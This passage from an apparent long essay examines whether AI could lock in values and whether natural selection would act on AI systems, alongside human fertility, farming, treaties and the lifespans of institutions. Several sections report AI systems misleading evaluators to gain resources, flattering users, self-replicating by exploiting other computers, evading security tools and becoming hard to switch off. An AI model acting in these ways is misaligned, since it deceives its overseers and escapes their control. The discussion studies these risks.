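Organisations change partly by replacing their members. An institution made of copies of the same AI system could avoid that, which weakens the comparison between the two. Software is a better comparison. An old program usually stops working because the machines and other programs around it have changed, even if its own code has not. A locked-in institution could face the same problem as its world changed. It could stop the changes if it controlled everything, but it would then have to accept stagnation.

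Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate part that learning doesn't change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share this uncertainty, so they propose resets and supervision. No one has tried these remedies at anything near the necessary scale or duration, and experiments on current models can test only the early stages of the problem.

Hanson's second objection is that stable values don't give anyone control of the world. Many immortal agents could compete with one another, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal too. He is right, and *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't dispute the point, because it assumes dominance and examines what would follow. Dominance would have to come from something else, such as a runaway lead by one AI project, which Hanson thinks unlikely, or an agreement among the great powers. With MacAskill's defended star systems, no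 single ruler is needed, but only after the settlers have finished dividing up space.

He adds that competition could also make values stable. In an unchanging environment, the fittest values might become the most common and stay that way. This would also look like lock-in, but selection would have produced it. He worries more about central powers strong enough to limit competition, because he thinks they would fix values much sooner.

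Finally, Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks nothing could last forever. This objection weakens claims that goals could be kept for trillions of years, but barely affects the claim that they could be kept for millions. Meeting aliens also might not end a lock-in, because each side could keep what it had if defence is easy.

### Would reflection bring all values together?

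Values might instead all change in the same direction. If minds of every kind reached the same conclusions after enough thought, the goals of intelligent beings would still determine the future, but it would matter much less who held power first. Orthogonality doesn't rule this out, because a machine could start with almost any goal and still give it up after long reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions that took philosophy seriously might converge in this way. In that case, only institutions that refused to ask certain questions could keep widely different values.

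MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting such agreement in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create a state of pure bliss, which the second might find close to worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

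The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. Mathematicians with very different backgrounds agree on theorems because proofs constrain what they can conclude, and moral facts might constrain reflection similarly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that even if such facts exist, people might not act on them. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may all agree on what is right and do something else. Bostrom makes the related point that machines might be excellent planners but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts or respond to them.

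If there are no such facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see even less reason to expect agreement. Two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical errors, which might settle many present disputes. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose machine advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who buys a birthday present for a partner despite suspecting that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

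Past moral agreement is also hard to interpret. Liberal values may have spread because people reasoned their way to them, or perhaps because industrial societies that held them grew richer and others followed. If wealth was the cause, competitive selection produced much of the agreement, and that agreement might not last once human labour had no economic value.

Even if reflection tended towards one answer, the methods for preventing drift would interfere with reaching it. An institution that restored its original judges whenever they began to doubt its principles would discard good arguments along with bad ones. It could keep a mistaken goal for as long as it stayed in power by never letting anyone think about the goal long enough to reject it.

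## The argument from evolutionary theory that selection would act on machines

The methods for preventing drift assume that one institution controls the machines it relies on. At present, many companies make AI systems, keep the ones that do well and abandon the rest, and nobody directs the process as a whole. Some writers argue that this process is natural selection and could change AI systems' goals regardless of what their makers intend. It is natural selection if AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

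### Do AI systems meet the three conditions?

AI systems vary. Companies sell several models each and often release new versions. Customers fine-tune copies (train them further for a particular job) and give them different instructions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it.

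Inheritance is usually easy to find too. A fine-tuned copy starts with everything the original learned. Even when a company trains a new model from scratch, it reuses data, designs and methods from earlier ones. Hendrycks thinks this is enough, because the condition requires only that each version resemble the one before. The condition might fail if AI systems began to design their own successors. Kenneth Harris of University College London points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) that such a successor could have little in common with its designer.

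The third condition holds because users keep some products and drop others. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Microsoft once made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but people left as more websites stopped working in it. The company released the last version in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

What counts as an individual is less clear. A running copy, a version of a model and a training method can all leave something like offspring. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. Boudry concludes that a chatbot gains nothing by deceiving a user, since its future copies don't depend on that conversation. But deception could spread if the chatbot's makers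 trained the next version on the answers that users liked.

The Price equation, a general formula for evolution, separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a trait:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of w(z′ − z)

Here z is the amount of the trait in a parent, z′ is the average amount in its offspring, and w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

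Suppose that half of all AI assistants flatter their users. Each flatterer leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each of the others leaves one. Selection then raises the share of flatterers from 50 percent to 54.5 percent. But if developers retrain the copies so that a tenth of the flatterers stop flattering, the share falls to 49.1 percent, even though selection still favours flattery. So we can predict little about how AI systems will change just from the fact that they meet Lewontin's conditions. We also need to know why people copy some systems and what they do to the copies.

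### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks expects competition to lead people to copy the wrong systems. Firms and armies would give work to AI because it was cheaper and faster than people. They would check the results carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. A company whose AI had written good advertisements from detailed instructions might simply ask it for a new campaign, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refused to do this would fall behind.

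Competition would also affect which AI systems people chose. An AI that is willing to break the law when it can get away with it has more options than a law-abiding one. An AI that is closely integrated into a company's daily work is hard to switch off, so it tends to last longer than one that is easy to remove. One that gathers money and influence may complete more tasks and attract more users. Even if some developers built unselfish systems, Hendrycks expects others to build selfish ones that would outcompete them.

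He uses "selfish" in a biological sense, to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene that made males spare these cubs would not last long.

This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, even if it has no selfish intent. An obedient accounting program could therefore count as selfish, and its success would not show that programs that resist being switched off will also succeed.

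His historical evidence has a similar weakness. Engineers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, but they understand much less about how later deep learning systems reach their decisions. This shows that developers will give up some understanding for better performance, but not that the systems have become more selfish.

Hendrycks's point about speed is stronger. AI systems might go through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime, so if selection did favour harmful traits, people might have little time to notice and respond. He allows that unprecedented global coordination, which is also one of the ways out that Assadi describes, could prevent the competition.

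### Domestication

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. A dog that attacked people was likely to leave no puppies. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of selection that includes breeding, but that his conclusion about selfishness holds only for selection that nobody guides.

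They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces" to explain the difference. The idea treats natural selection as a matter of degree and rates each population on several scales by how closely its evolution resembles the textbook case. Some scales that matter for AI are below.

| Scale | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Small random mutations | Mostly deliberate changes, sometimes complete redesigns |
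| Where an individual's traits come from | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider deliberate direction the most important of these differences. They describe present AI systems as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-5 didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

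Competition might still produce systems that no individual breeder wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition sometimes makes products safer, as in air travel, where airlines want a reputation for safety and regulators investigate accidents. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes. An AI that misleads people successfully may look like one that works well, so customers wouldn't know to reject it.

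Boudry and Friederich suggest the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Human intelligence has already weakened natural selection, through lower birth rates and the breeding of plants and animals. They suggest that greater intelligence would weaken it further, since a superintelligence would be unlikely to leave its own improvement to blind trial and error. This supports the weak reading of the claim but not the strong one, since competition could still select among the superintelligence's designs, as it does among Assadi's digital minds.

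### When domestication would end

An animal becomes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. By the same test, AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time. For selection to act on them, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on. Most computer viruses don't meet this condition, because they spread without changing. Boudry and Friederich add that an intelligent system outside human control might plan its own evolution, and so be neither domesticated nor subject to blind selection.

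The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI development is moving towards the second kind.

One of their reasons is that anyone can copy and alter a model whose parameters are public. Its maker may have selected it for docility, but a later user may select versions that evade filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many different people is still breeding, and that thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He also argues that AI systems are less likely to converge on selfishness if users all want different things.

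Müller and his co-authors also argue that farm animals are a poor comparison for AI. Breeding cows for better milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers breed for intelligence, and human control depends on people being more intelligent than what they breed. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Developers now sell agents that can write code and use the internet, which give a more capable agent more ways to get around a restriction.

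Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and had done so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behaviour. The behaviour does show that the ability to reproduce could come from ordinary training for other purposes, before any natural selection.

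Attempts to destroy escaped systems could make the survivors harder to control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a hundred out of a million self-copying programs can evade a security tool, and the tool destroys 99.9 percent of the others, the evaders' share rises from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. If both kinds then multiply equally fast, a second use raises their share to about 99 percent.

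Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not destroyed the internet. He recognises that humans are an awkward exception, since they drove many large animals to extinction, but he answers that feral AI would face capable domesticated AI on the human side. That answer works only if people can keep the domesticated AI loyal.

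If the danger begins when people lose control of how machines reproduce, regulators need a way to tell when that loss is close. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks. It would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that can't copy itself alone might be able to with the right tools and accounts.

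### Mathematical models of evolving AI

Several models from 2026 show what selection would do under particular assumptions. They test whether the conclusions of Hendrycks and his critics follow from their premises, but none measures how strong selection on real AI systems is.

In Harris's model, AI programs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. A program's success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose program A leaves four successors, and each descendant leaves one. Program B leaves two, and each descendant also leaves two. In the third generation, A has four descendants and B has eight, although A had more in the first.

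Harris proves that fitness, here the computing power people allot to a program, need not rise over time, because a line of programs could design worse and worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies, the population approaches the highest fitness it can reach. Designing successors deliberately therefore doesn't end selection, and the ability to copy a design exactly makes selection more effective.

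In Harris's model, if people give a program computing power partly for its real ability and partly because it has misled them, selection increases both ability and deception. Boudry and Friederich had objected that the argument is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. But in Harris's model, programs don't need a motive. Some happen to mislead their evaluators, and those programs get more descendants. This happens even while people control reproduction, so domestication alone would not prevent it. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement.

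In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe how selection could favour AI that helps people. Their model divides AI systems into helpful ones, which spend some of their resources on people, and self-directed ones, which use all their resources to copy themselves. Helpful systems multiply more slowly in normal times. But related systems share software and computers, so they can all fail at once, and after such a failure people may prefer to restart the ones that helped them.

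Suppose that in an ordinary year each self-directed copy becomes 2 copies and each helpful copy becomes 1.6. One year in ten, a fault stops every copy in the family, and people restart 80 percent of the helpful ones and none of the self-directed ones. The table shows how families with different proportions of helpful copies would do.

| Helpful copies | Ordinary year | Year with a fault | Long-run growth |
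|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grows to 2 times its size | Dies out | None |
| Half | Grows to 1.8 times its size | Shrinks to 0.4 times its size | 55% a year |
| All | Grows to 1.6 times its size | Shrinks to 0.8 times its size | 49% a year |

With these numbers, half the copies in the fastest-growing family are helpful. But if self-directed copies could restart 30 percent of their own number after a fault, or if people restarted that many by mistake, the fastest-growing family would have no helpful copies. The protection therefore disappears well before AI can do without people entirely.

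Lo and Zhao describe other reasons selection may not keep AI systems helpful enough to humans. A growing AI population may have to share a limited amount of human help. Telling helpful systems from the rest also takes effort, and since everyone benefits from the result, each person gains by leaving the work to others. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humans to survive. Stronger penalties for self-directed behaviour don't always solve the problem, because when people judge imperfectly, a very strong penalty can make hiding the behaviour more advantageous than giving it up.

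*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) raises the possibility that humans and AI might instead become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as one unit. Harming people would then reduce the AI's chances of survival, but Lo and Zhao's results show that greater independence could easily break such a partnership.

In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare ordinary natural selection with two faster processes. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the other, AI agents also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the agents that test variants adapt fastest. But if their test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Foresight can therefore reduce the role of blind selection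 without producing the outcome anyone intended. Natural selection may eventually correct the error, because it acts on real results rather than test scores, but this could be slow.

### Institutions that need people less

Selection could also act on institutions, even if every AI system remained obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. People also influence institutions by voting, striking or boycotting, but these methods work better when the institution needs the people using them.

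If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken, even if no human or AI planned it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose to faster competitors. People would stop training for jobs they expected machines to do, which would make the machines more necessary. Companies could use their growing profits to lobby for laws that favoured automation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

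In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or public payments, but their share of economic decisions keeps shrinking. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. The paper argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because every company could have a perfectly obedient AI and still have to reduce human oversight to keep up with its rivals.

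This would give AI systems most of the power to shape events, which is the second of the four propositions behind the claim. But it counts against the third, because competition among firms and states would still determine which values prevailed.

One criticism is that these scenarios assume steady technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt the process before institutions stopped needing people. But the interruption might only delay the process if the competitive pressures returned afterwards.

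It is also unclear how much good government depends on a government needing its people. Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and gas yet still answers to voters, which is some evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It is only a partial test, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work.

### Descendants that want descendants

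Even agents that fully understood selection might not escape it. The drives that evolution gave humans can fail to produce descendants when conditions change, as when people use contraception. Hanson (2021) argues in *On Evolved Values* that a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any surroundings. He predicts that with enough further evolution, our biological or artificial descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

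A world government would not necessarily prevent this. If it decided who could reproduce, Hanson expects selection to favour whoever was best at influencing it or winning its approval. The only way he sees to avoid this is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks such a civilisation might slowly decay, and does not consider the attempt worthwhile.

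If Hanson is right, the beings in power would deliberately pursue the same outcome that selection favours, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether evolution or their goals were responsible. The claim would be true on the weak reading, because intelligent beings would plan everything that mattered, but false on the strong reading, because competition would have selected their goals.

However, selection can favour goals only through the behaviour they produce, and different goals may produce the same behaviour. If one of Christiano's patient agents could keep its successors loyal using almost none of its resources, selection would not favour an agent that wanted successors for their own sake over it. Hanson argues only that evolved values will lead to roughly the same behaviour as wanting descendants, and only in the environments where selection took place. The two agents might act very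 differently once the competition was over.

Hanson later qualified the essay, adding that there may be many stable arrangements and that in some of them the best way to reproduce might also serve other values. For example, a society might let only music lovers copy themselves. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for very long.

He had applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Settlers arrive at a star, build a colony and send out "seeds" to more distant stars, where the process repeats. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed places, the settlers at the frontier will eventually be those whose methods sustain the highest average speed. Settlers who prefer to stay longer at each star fall behind.

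Suppose two groups travel ten light years at a time at half the speed of light, so that each journey takes 20 years. One group spends 100 years at each star before moving on, and the other spends 200. After a million years the first group has travelled about 83,000 light years and the second about 45,000. Everyone at the frontier belongs to the first group, whatever most settlers wanted at the start. This is why Hanson thinks he can predict how settlers at the frontier will behave without knowing much about their original preferences.

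The prediction depends on many generations. In the example, the faster group founds more than 8,000 colonies in succession, and its methods can change with each one. *Space races* points out that settlers who made much longer journeys would pass through few generations, so competition among them might lead to different strategies. Their original goals would then be more likely to survive the trip.

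Hanson's model also assumes that nobody controls the frontier. According to Hanson (2008), the settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate as little as wild species do, he expects selection to determine whether they use up their surroundings as fast as possible or try to preserve them.

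## What history shows about choice, competition and growth

Hanson's settlers are imaginary, but real people have been through thousands of generations of selection and several great changes in how they live. We can test parts of the claim against that record, though it comes from a single planet and some of it contains very few independent cases.

### Birth rates below replacement

Contraception is the clearest case so far of people's goals overriding reproduction, because it lets them have sex without having children. Bostrom therefore says in *The Future of Humanity* that human instincts no longer maximise fitness.

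The effect is large. Women averaged 3.3 children in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of United Nations figures. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that the world's population would peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University argued in August 2026 that birth rates were falling even faster than this. They used newer birth statistics to put the 2026 rate at no more than 2.19, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. The replacement rate, at which each generation of women is as large as the last, is about 2.1 where few people die young and slightly higher worldwide. They warn against naming 2026 as the year the world fell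 below replacement, because the gap is a few hundredths of a child and the error in the statistics may be larger. Their model puts the population peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the UN puts it at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. They also found that birth rates were trending down in 219 countries and territories, with no clear levelling off in any of them, according to Red Star News's *Global Fertility May Fall Below Replacement for the First Time in 2026* (2026).

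Natural selection acts on differences in how many children people have. It continues even if everyone has fewer children, as long as some people still have more than others for reasons their children inherit.

### Selection in recent human populations

Natural selection has continued through all of recorded history. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether when a person lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for how closely the people were related. A steady trend that ancestry can't explain is a sign of selection. They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 percent.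 For instance, the variant for blood group B rose from almost zero to about 10 percent of gene copies in 6,000 years.

These changes are slow. The median advantage was 0.86 percent, and in the team's model a variant with that advantage takes about 31,000 years to go from 1 percent of the population to 50 percent. Selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2 percent of all the change in how common variants were, and chance, migration and other kinds of selection accounted for the rest. Selection can also reverse direction. A variant that makes tuberculosis much more likely spread between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, reached about 9 percent, and has since fallen to about 3 percent.

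Evidence from outside Europe is thinner. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 clear signals of natural selection.

Researchers can directly compare living people's genes with how many children they have. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) gave 109,120 Icelanders a polygenic score, a sum of many tiny genetic effects that together predict a trait, here years of schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer, mainly because they started having children later. The link remained after the team adjusted for how much schooling people had actually had. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade.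 At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. However, the score captures less than 4 percent of the variation in schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the whole genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

Akbari and colleagues found the opposite trend in the distant past. Combinations of genetic variants that now predict more schooling became more common over ten thousand years, with most of the increase occurring before about 2,000 years ago. Nobody knows how those variants affected people who had no schools.

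*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) tested 33 polygenic scores on 409,629 people in Britain and found that 23 were correlated with having more or fewer children than others born in the same year. The effects were small, but they were much stronger among people with low incomes and little education, and they reversed among older mothers. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that someone who can earn more can afford more children but also gives up more pay to raise them, and that the second effect dominates at low incomes.

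If that is right, wages and childcare help determine which genes spread, and people have a good deal of control over both. In Soviet Estonia, for example, the state allocated most housing, and a young couple with a child had a much better chance of getting a flat. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, think this helped keep first births early until the late 1980s. In their register of Estonians born between 1925 and 1977, women with only primary education had 2.14 children on average and women with degrees had 1.74. Among men the order was reversed, with 1.64 and 1.98, although the register misses some fathers, probably more of the less educated ones. They measured schooling and not genes, so only part of these differences, if any, would pass to the next generation. Having a last child late raised family size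 most among the least educated, yet in recent generations they stopped having children earliest, so behaviour did not simply follow the selection pressures.

So intelligence has not ended selection on humans, but customs and technology change within decades, while genes take millennia. Anyone who expects AGI this century can ignore genetic selection until then. That reasoning depends on how slowly human generations pass, so it wouldn't carry over to software.

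### Would selection bring large families back?

Some researchers think selection will reverse the fall in births much sooner. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, draw on twin and family studies in which genetic differences explain 20 to 40 percent of the variation in family size. They built a figure of 30 percent into the UN's 2017 projections.

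Their mechanism depends on the fact that most children come from larger families than the average couple has. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average couple has two, but the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. When family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for chance counts, the average child's family is exactly one child larger than the average couple's. Children inherit 30 percent of that difference, so fertility rises by 0.3 children in each generation:

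change per generation = heritability × (family size of the average child − average family size) = 0.3 × 1

Applying this rule to every country that had finished its transition to small families raised the projected world fertility rate in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21, and the projected population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

The rule adds the same 0.3 whatever else is happening, so fertility can only rise once the transition is over. In rich countries it has mostly fallen. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the world rate in 2026 is already lower than Collins and Page projected for 2100. Collins and Page did say that cultural change could make the rise faster or slower than in their model. The economist Bryan Caplan is among those who still expect selection to end the decline before long, according to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Hanson's blog.

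Culture could keep births low in two ways. First, high-fertility groups may come to want fewer children. In the United States, religious women still have larger families than other women, but average family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Second, children may leave the group. If women in a community have three children on average, 1.5 of them daughters, and 40 percent of the daughters leave, each generation that stays is only 0.9 times as large as the last, so the community shrinks.

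A community can also grow even as members leave, if it has enough children. The Hutterites had nine children per woman, so they could have lost three quarters of their daughters and still grown. Bostrom notes that they did grow despite high rates of departure. The Amish in North America numbered about 400,000 in 2024 and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that pace they would reach 300 million in about 190 years. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model which implies that low fertility can last only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing, since the people who resist the old ones multiply.

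The 219 countries are closer to one test of the decline in fertility than to 219, because they copied one another's customs and used the same contraceptives. The test has also been short, since the pill has existed for less than three generations. The decline also depended on children being able to reject their parents' way of life, which an exact copy of a program could not do. High-fertility groups have been held back because some of their children leave. If an AI system wanted many copies of itself and got them, every copy would want the same, and that limit would disappear unless someone else controlled the copying.

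### How farming spread

Farming is Assadi's main example of a great change that competition produced without anyone choosing it. People invented farming independently in several places, including the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, so it was not a single accident. But they all did so after the last ice age, and a warmer, steadier climate may have been a common cause.

Ancient DNA shows that Europe's first farmers descended mostly from people who had moved in from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and only partly from local hunter-gatherers who took up farming. Farming spread by about a kilometre a year, too slowly for anyone to have seen the whole process, let alone stopped it. Farmers also didn't need to win many battles, because a population that grows just 0.1 percent a year faster than its neighbours increases 20-fold relative to them over 3,000 years.

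It is less certain whether farming made people worse off. Assadi relies on studies of skeletons in which early farmers show more signs of hunger and disease. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the bones of prehistoric Europeans with their DNA and found that early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than expected from their genes, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. But Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that illness takes time to mark a skeleton. People who die quickly leave unmarked bones, so more marks could mean that more people recovered. This objection applies less to height. The results also differ by region, and some sites in South-East Asia show no clear decline in health.

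Individuals chose to plant each field, and communities sometimes changed their minds. In Britain, people largely gave up growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their livestock. A worsening climate may have pushed them into it. But nobody decided that farmers should fill most of the world's good land, and Assadi's argument depends on that point.

The change later altered the people themselves. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, denser settlements and life alongside animals. This is a mild example of Assadi's warning that competition can change the competitors before they can stop it.

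Farming is still weak evidence about how governments that can coordinate would act. As Assadi acknowledges, Stone Age bands had no way of agreeing on anything across a continent.

### Where agreement beat competition

Governments have since shown that they can sometimes cooperate to stop a shared harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Each country gained from using them and suffered only a small part of the damage. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect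 the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

Enforcement worked too. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

The CFC treaty was an easy case, though. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were available, and no country risked losing a war by switching. The treaty shows that almost all states can give up something profitable when they lose little by it and cheating leaves traces in the air. It doesn't show that they could give up something that decides which societies prevail, as farming did and AI may.

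States accept some larger competitive disadvantages without a treaty. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and that this causes illness and lost work. Those countries have still survived. Countries with very different governments also adopted similar rules on human cloning.

Assadi gives two reasons why this slack might not last. First, people today live far above subsistence, so they can be inefficient and still survive, but if output eventually stops growing and population does not, the surplus will disappear. Second, technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions is the best for long enough to drive out the others, but if it stopped changing, selection would have time to find whatever worked best. The first reason looks weaker while birth rates are falling, unless machines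 that copy themselves drive population growth instead.

### How long institutions have lasted

No order people have set up has come close to being permanent. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old ones were about as likely to fall in any given year as young ones. If so, an empire had about a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) later analyzed several hundred premodern states and found that the risk of collapse rose during the first two centuries. Neither result fits MacAskill's idea of a regime that becomes safer the longer it survives.

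Companies die sooner, and dictatorships often end with the dictator. In *The Mortality of Companies*, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and found that about half disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever their age. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause, so many of these firms' factories and staff carried on under other owners.

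Religions have lasted longest. Buddhism is about 2,500 years old, the Catholic Church is nearly 2,000, and Judaism is older than both. Small communities can also last, and Assadi mentions villages in Switzerland and Japan that have shared common land under their own rules for centuries. But far more cults and customs have been forgotten, and those that survived have changed. A medieval pope would recognise the creed of today's Church but probably not its views on religious freedom.

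Some of the things that ended past institutions would matter less to machines.

| What ended it | A past case | Would it threaten rule by machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after he died | Less, since software doesn't age, but its owners may replace it with a newer version |
| Invasion | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec Empire | Yes, as long as there are rivals |
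| Desertion | Russian soldiers refused to put down the crowds in 1917 | Less, if the machines are loyal, but one flaw could affect every copy |
| New technology | Ottoman cannon broke the walls of Constantinople in 1453 | Yes, and perhaps more often if AI speeds up invention |

Death is the cause of change that machines most obviously remove. Assadi counts it among the main reasons that values change, because successors disagree with the people they replace. But removing it might not prevent much change. By Sandberg's estimate, mentioned earlier, dictators who didn't age would have held power for only about four more years on average, since most would have lost it some other way.

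There are thousands of cases here, far more than for farming or falling births, but all had mortal members and nearly all had rivals. They are a fair guide to how long an AI company or an AI-run state would last among competitors. They are a much weaker guide to a single institution with no competitors at all, because there has never been one.

### Does growth point to a break?

Christiano argues in his essay on three impacts that a sudden acceleration in growth would not be new. By his figures, about 10,000 years ago the world economy took over 1,500 years to double. The doubling time fell to about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 years in the 20th.

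| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 years ago | Over 1,500 years | Under 0.05% |
| 17th century | About 150 years | 0.5% |
| 20th century | About 15 years | 4.7% |

One more step of the same size would cut the doubling time to a year and a half, or growth of about 59 percent a year.

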